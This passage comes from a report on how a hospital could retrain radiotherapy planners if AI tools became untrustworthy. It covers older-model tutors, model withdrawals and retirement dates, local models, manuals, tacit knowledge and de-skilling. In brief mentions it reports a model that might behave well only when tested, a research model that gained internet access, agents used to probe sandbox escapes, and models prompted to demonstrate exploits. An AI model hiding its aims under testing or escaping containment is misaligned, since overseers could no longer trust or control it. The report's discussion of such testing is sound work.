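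The expert should also test for sycophancy by posing as a trainee who confidently states something false, and then press the tutor for a finished plan to see whether it provides one.

Samples provide much less evidence about hidden aims, since a model that could tell when someone was testing it might behave well only then. The hospital would need other evidence, such as a credible explanation of the newer model's failure that doesn't apply to the older one. It can also rely less on the tutor's honesty by taking every lesson from a manual that people wrote and checked, and by having the planning software or a qualified colleague judge every exercise. These limits leave a dishonest tutor few chances to do harm, but they also make the tutor less useful, because it can't fill gaps in the manual.

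Someone should record the model's exact version, the date its training ended, its hash, the task the hospital has approved it for, the test results and what would lead the hospital to stop using it. A hospital that had approved Opus 4.7 as a tutor in June 2026 would have had to reconsider that decision on 30 July, and to do so it would have needed to know which version it was running. It might well have kept the model, since a quiz on a manual is very different from a security test.

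## Manuals, local models and people who kept the skill

A hospital may trust an older model and still be unable to use it, because the maker has switched it off or the network is down. The table compares what five possible teachers would need in a crisis.

| Teacher | Power | Network | Hardware | A willing company | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted older model | At the hospital and the data centre | Yes | Any computer | Yes | An account and tested instructions |
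| Local model | For one computer | No | A computer with plenty of memory | No | Download, test and store a copy |
| Narrow tutoring program | For the computers that run it | Only if it uses central servers | Ordinary computers, sometimes servers | Often, for licences and updates | Years of work to build it |
| Stored manuals | None for paper | No | A shelf or a disk | No | Choose, check and update them |
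| Human instructors | Only for the equipment they teach on | No | Practice cases and planning software | No, but their employer may have to release them | Find them and agree terms |

Without power, this hospital can't treat anyone, however well its staff can plan, because its treatment machines and planning software need electricity too. Printed manuals have a bigger advantage in work that has to continue through a power cut, such as running a water supply by hand. For most office and hospital skills, whether the teacher needs a network or a company's help matters more than whether it needs power.

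### How far a withdrawal might reach

In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, although the government's order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and access through the big cloud companies was to follow. A hospital could therefore lose a model because of a rule aimed at somebody else, and how long it waited to get the model back could depend on its country and supplier.

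Older models kept running because officials left them out of the order. The government was concerned about a method of getting Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and found that all of them, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic used this to argue that the order was unjustified, but a government that still considered the demonstration dangerous could have used the same result to justify withdrawing the older models too.

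OpenAI paused particular uses of its models in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued. In September, the company paused training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error.

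That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training and internal use, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Another pause would not be surprising. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

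A company can also hold back new models while leaving existing ones in use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic did this at the end of November 2026. Such a pause might help keep older models available, because Anthropic retires them to free computing capacity for new ones.

None of these events would have stopped an older hosted model from teaching. The only one that took models away from the public lasted 19 days. The reason to store local copies is therefore the possibility of a wider withdrawal than any in 2026, one that shut down data centres or cut networks.

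The hospital might choose to disconnect its computers for days or weeks if it feared an attack through a software flaw. During its tests, OpenAI found such a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. While the hospital was disconnected, the older model would keep running in its data centre, but nobody at the hospital could reach it.

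Buying tutors from several suppliers might not help much, since they may all run on the same model. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that depending on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. A local copy avoids this danger, but legal orders could still restrict its use. If a government ordered people to stop running a certain open-weight model, the hospital would have to stop using the copy on its laptop, even though it still worked. Of the teachers in the table, only paper manuals and human instructors would be largely unaffected by an order about AI.

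### How long makers keep older models running

Companies also retire hosted models in ordinary times. The table gives the dates for some of Anthropic's models, as listed in the company's *Model deprecations*. The first date comes from the model's technical name and is close to its release date.

| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
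| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

A hospital that wanted an AI tutor at least two years old would usually have to look beyond AI companies' regular services. In mid-October 2026, the oldest model in Anthropic's regular service was Sonnet 4.5, which was just over a year old and already had a retirement date. A model that old may predate the fault that caused the crisis if the fault is recent, but not if it goes back several generations of models.

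Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. That is less than nine weeks, while relearning with a tutor took 16 to 18 weeks in the main example earlier. A hospital could start a course and lose its tutor halfway through. A company might well postpone a retirement in an emergency, but its published terms don't require it to.

Companies that resell access to AI models set their own dates for withdrawing them. GitHub (2026) scheduled Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for removal from its programming assistant, Copilot, on 1 September, though Anthropic would not retire either model before late November. A hospital that uses a model through another company's product therefore needs to check that company's dates as well as the maker's.

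When a model retires, its maker may redirect requests to a newer one instead of letting them fail. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a list compiled from the makers' own pages, says that from 1 December 2026 Google would automatically send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is convenient for most customers because their software keeps working. But for a hospital that had chosen the older model because it distrusted newer ones, the redirect would be worse than an error message, because staff could continue their lessons without knowing that the model had changed.

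#### Promises to preserve old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had not seen another AI lab go this far. The promise is valuable because the company could bring back an old model if it needed one.

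However, preserving a model's parameters does not keep it in service. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in line with the number it offers. It made no promise about who could use a preserved model in an emergency or how quickly the model could be running again. It also did not list providing a fallback in a crisis among its reasons for preserving models, which were research, users' attachment to particular models, the models' possible welfare, and the risk that a model facing replacement might misbehave.

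Opus 3 is an exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic kept the model open to paying users after its retirement in January 2026. A professional body could try to negotiate a similar arrangement for a model it had tested as a tutor, though access would still depend on the company and a network.

### A model on the hospital's own computer

An open-weight model on a hospital's own computer has no retirement date. The main practical limit is memory. Gemma 4 31B, the small model that taught adults reasonably well in StudentBench, has about 31 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 62 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to about 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way,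 needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on most recent laptops.

A good laptop can therefore probably hold a model that explains a school-level subject, sets exercises and answers questions about a page of text. Compression usually makes a model slightly less accurate, so the StudentBench result is only a rough guide to the laptop version. The 8-billion-parameter model is a riskier choice, because small models made more factual errors in Hazra and colleagues' tests. The hospital should test the exact compressed copy it plans to use, on the computer that will run it.

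One laptop can comfortably serve one trainee. Ten dosimetrists learning at once would need several laptops or a shared workstation, and someone would have to know how to start the software without looking up instructions online. Both problems are easy to solve in advance. A yearly test with the network unplugged would show whether the local copy still works. The test should include a lesson, not just a check that the program opens.

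### What manuals do well

A printed manual doesn't change after printing, and experts can inspect every page. Its printing date shows which AI systems could have influenced it. A manual from 2015 can't contain errors introduced by a language model, but one from 2026 might, even if it came out before the crisis, because its authors may have used AI to draft it. The date on a digital file is weaker evidence because anyone with access to the file can alter it, so the hospital would need a stored hash to check the file, as it would for a local model.

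General reference works are easy to store. Kiwix, a non-profit that distributes websites for offline use, offers a copy of the English Wikipedia that takes up roughly 100 gigabytes and fits on a small, inexpensive disk. But Wikipedia's rules exclude instruction manuals, so its articles explain what radiotherapy is but not how to plan it. An encyclopedia would help a trainee most with background, such as the physics of radiation.

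Technical and military manuals are much closer to what a relearner needs. The maintenance tables in US Army manuals list each part to check, how to check it, and which faults make the equipment unfit for use. The US Navy's training series on electricity and electronics has 24 modules that include questions and answers for people studying alone. Similarly, a hospital would want a checklist for each dose-planning procedure and a set of old cases with approved plans. The cases matter more, because a trainee can't tell from reading a procedure whether she can carry it out.

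Manuals are especially good for fixed facts. QUANTEC, a set of medical reviews from 2010, estimated that a dose of 50 gray to the spinal cord carries about a 0.2% risk of seriously injuring it. A dosimetrist can look this up instead of relying on her memory or a chatbot, but she also has to read the conditions. The estimate applies to patients who receive the dose in standard daily amounts of 2 gray, and using it for a treatment that delivers a few large doses would be dangerous. Researchers may also have revised a figure since the manual was printed, so the hospital should keep a dated list of corrections with it.

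People can have good documents and still fail to solve a problem. The fleet technicians in the Digital Tutor assessment had notes and reference discs with them but solved only about half of the problems. They may not have known where to look, or may have misunderstood what they found. A tutor can help with both by asking what the learner has tried.

### Knowledge that never reached the page

Practitioners also have tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but can't fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that even designing nuclear weapons depends on it. They interviewed designers and other staff from the American weapons laboratories. Designers relied on computer simulations that simplified the physics, so they needed judgement to decide when to believe the results.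 They developed that judgement by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of real tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough and no new designers learned the craft, nuclear weapons would become "uninvented" in a qualified sense. People could build them again, but they would have to rediscover much that the surviving documents didn't contain.

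Other countries' bomb programs offer some evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. By 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets didn't test their copy until 1949. Los Alamos had carried out its first test a little over two years after opening. However, the Soviet Union also had to produce its own plutonium, which could explain most of the delay. The interviews are better evidence because they describe how designers used tacit knowledge.

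#### Fogbank

The United States had trouble of this kind with Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of how its plant made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to produce it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, and the problem contributed to a delay of about a year in refurbishing the W76 warhead.

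Better records alone would not have solved the Fogbank problem. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), Los Alamos National Laboratory's account, explains that engineers rebuilt the old process, but the product was not always right because a modern cleaning method removed a chemical from the raw material. In the original process, that chemical had produced an impurity that Fogbank needed. The people who first made Fogbank hadn't known this, so they couldn't have written it in a manual or told an apprentice.

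An older language model would have been little help with the impurity either, since it could only have learned what somebody had written down. The engineers found the answer by comparing old and new material and investigating the difference. The Fogbank case is therefore a reason for an organisation to keep samples of good work as well as instructions. A hospital would keep complete old treatment plans that qualified people made and checked, with every setting of the planning software preserved. A dosimetrist whose plans were worse than the old ones might then trace the difference to a setting that nobody had thought to mention.

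The Fogbank case shouldn't discourage hospitals too much. Fogbank came from a secret industrial process at one site, whereas thousands of people around the world know how to plan radiotherapy and many have taught it. The agency also managed to make Fogbank again in the end. Hospitals would probably lose less knowledge about dose planning than was lost about Fogbank, but some of what they lose will be local, such as how a particular surgeon likes difficult cases handled.

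### People who can still do the work

Human instructors are the best source of tacit knowledge, because they can watch a trainee work and notice what she is missing. They can also supervise the checked plans that set a minimum time for relearning, which neither a manual nor an AI tutor can do. But there are too few of them, and everyone needs them at the same time.

A hospital can look for people who still know how to plan cases in places the crisis is less likely to have affected, such as hospitals that adopted AI planning late or only for simple cases, where staff will have stayed in practice. Recently retired colleagues could also help, though their skills fade too and their licences may have lapsed. It would help to keep a printed list of such people, with an agreement about pay and insurance, and to invite them in once a year to plan a few cases.

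The hospital can also record its experts before they leave, as the developers of the Digital Tutor did. A senior dosimetrist could plan 20 awkward cases on video while explaining each decision to a junior colleague, whose questions would help bring out steps that experts often skip because they seem obvious. The recordings would miss some of what the expert knows, but they would give later trainees, and any tutor, much better material than a procedure written from memory.

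### A local model that cites the manual

A local model and a manual can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The hospital divides the manual into short passages, each labelled with its page number. When a trainee asks a question, a search program finds the passages that seem closest to it and adds them to the question. The hospital instructs the model to answer only from those passages, to give the page for every claim, and to say so if the passages don't contain the answer. Computer scientists call this retrieval-augmented generation.

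The page number makes checking much faster. In an earlier example, checking each of the 200 points in a course took three minutes, or ten hours in all. If the trainee can go straight to the right page and check each point in 30 seconds, the total falls to an hour and 40 minutes. A simple program can help by confirming that any sentence the model quotes appears on the page.

Research on other systems suggests that this reduces errors but leaves many. In 2024, *Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested commercial legal research tools that worked this way. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support their answers, between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 without the legal databases did worse. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, found that about a quarter of the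 citations in AI search results did not fully support the sentences they were attached to.

Current models are probably better at this, and one checked manual is easier to search than a country's case law or the whole web. But the legal tools ran on much larger computers than a laptop. No experiment seems to have tested a laptop model that teaches an occupation from a manual, so a hospital would have to measure its own error rate.

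A correct citation can still mislead a trainee, because the search program might find the page with the spinal cord limit but miss the page that explains when the limit applies. The trainee would confirm that the number was quoted correctly, then use it for the wrong kind of treatment. Whoever prepares the manual can reduce this risk by putting each limit and its conditions in one passage. The trainee should also read whole chapters, at least for anything that could injure a patient.

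The arrangement also can't supply tacit knowledge, because the model is allowed to answer only from what is written. This limitation is worth accepting in a crisis of trust, because an instructor can fill the gaps that the model flags. If a less restricted model filled some gaps with guesses, nobody would know which ones.

### Whether a tutor weakens the case for practice

A hospital that expects a tutor on a stored laptop to retrain its staff has less reason to keep them in practice with regular manual planning. This is a serious objection to the proposal, because staff who have stayed in practice are a better safeguard than any tutor.

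By the earlier estimates, the dosimetrist in the main example needed 20 weeks to relearn the skill without a tutor, and a colleague who had kept most of it needed eight, so keeping in practice saved 12 weeks. With the better tutor they needed 15.7 and 6.3 weeks, so practice saved 9.4. On these invented but plausible figures, the tutor reduces the value of practice by about a fifth. A manager who understood this would cut practice very little, if at all. The danger is that managers might cut it too much because they imagine a tutor could retrain everyone in a few days.

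Supporters of the proposal can reply that a hospital can do both. If staff spend one day a month planning old cases without their usual AI, using the local model and the manuals when they get stuck, they keep some of their skill. The hospital also finds out whether the laptop starts, which pages are out of date and how often the tutor is wrong. This reply is convincing for a hospital that holds those days, but the objection still applies in full to one that buys only the tutor.

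#### When to work without AI

Whether practice is worthwhile depends on the task. *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) analyses a person who sometimes has access to AI and must do the task alone when she doesn't. It finds that she should use AI whenever she can for some tasks, but avoid it for others even when it is available. The better choice depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often she has access to AI.

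A simplified example, not from the paper, shows how the better choice can switch between never using the AI and always using it when possible. Suppose the AI's work scores 95 out of 100, a practised person's scores 85, and an unpractised person's scores 40. If the AI is available for a share p of the tasks, someone who uses it whenever she can averages 95p + 40(1 − p), while someone who never uses it averages 85. Relying on the AI is therefore better when p is above about 0.82. If skill faded only to 70, relying on it would be better when p was above 0.6.

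With an AI that works 99% of the time, the average score is about 94, which strongly favours using it. But if the failures all come at once, every patient in that period gets a plan that scores 40. People would also get some practice if they did a few tasks without AI each week, whereas they would have none going into an outage that comes once in several years. A hospital should therefore base its decision on how bad the worst month could be, as well as on the average.

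#### Giving people some of the AI's work

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that a system for assigning tasks should occasionally give people work it would otherwise give to AI, purely to maintain their skills. They call this introducing "minor inefficiencies". They also suggest that the system should track what junior staff can do and give them tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with the AI helping less as they improve. The proposal is sensible, but they have not tested it.

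Manual practice could slow work down only slightly. One radiotherapy worker quoted earlier thought it would be hard to win support for it because the AI tool made everyone 15% faster. Suppose a plan takes 100 minutes with the tool and 115 without it. If staff make one plan in five by hand, the average rises to 103 minutes, an increase of 3%. In a team of ten, that is about a third of one person's time. People who are out of practice would be slower at first, but with a difference of 15%, a team could probably spare the time.

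One plan in five might not be enough to keep the skill, however. Park and colleagues' full equation for human capability includes the share of work that people delegate, D, and the rate at which they forget, β:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In their simulations, Park and colleagues found that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. The resulting level could still be low. Average capability fell to 0.162 when the AI's ability reached 0.90 on their scale, and 92% more than that would be only about 0.31.

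The equation also shows that no fixed share of practice suits every skill. If D stays at 0.8 and ε is small enough to ignore, capability settles at 1 − 4β/α. People whose learning rate is 20 times their forgetting rate keep a capability of 0.8, those at ten times keep 0.6, and those at four times or less lose almost everything. In the rates that Park and colleagues estimated from national mathematics scores, learning is only a little over three times as fast as forgetting, so practising on one task in five would not be enough there. Schoolchildren's scores are a poor guide to dosimetrists, so the hospital would do better to test its staff's unaided work every few months and increase the practice if it got worse.

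#### Why organisations put it off

Even an employer who expects AI use to erode workers' skills has a reason to delay acting, because the productivity gains come first. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models an employer who chooses how heavily a worker uses AI, trading productivity now against the worker's skill later. The model separates gains that depend on the worker's expertise from gains that don't. If much of the tool's value depends on experts who can correct it, practice is worth the lost output even if no crisis comes.

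Ordinary performance figures can make the delay look sensible. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives an example in which staff working with AI fall from 90 points to 85, while the same staff working without it fall from 80 to 70. The AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, even though staff score lower both with and without it. A hospital manager who looked only at that gap would conclude that the software had become more valuable and that manual practice was a waste of time.

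Skills may be harder to preserve if manual practice starts late. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model people who delegate more when the AI outperforms them and lose skill when they don't use it. People in the model end up either highly skilled or permanently reliant on the AI. A sharp boundary separates the two groups, so small differences in early delegation can have lasting effects. This is a theoretical result, and a hospital could presumably break the pattern by ordering its staff to practise. But it is a reason to begin manual planning days when the AI system arrives, while everybody can still do the work and the senior dosimetrists are there to mark it.
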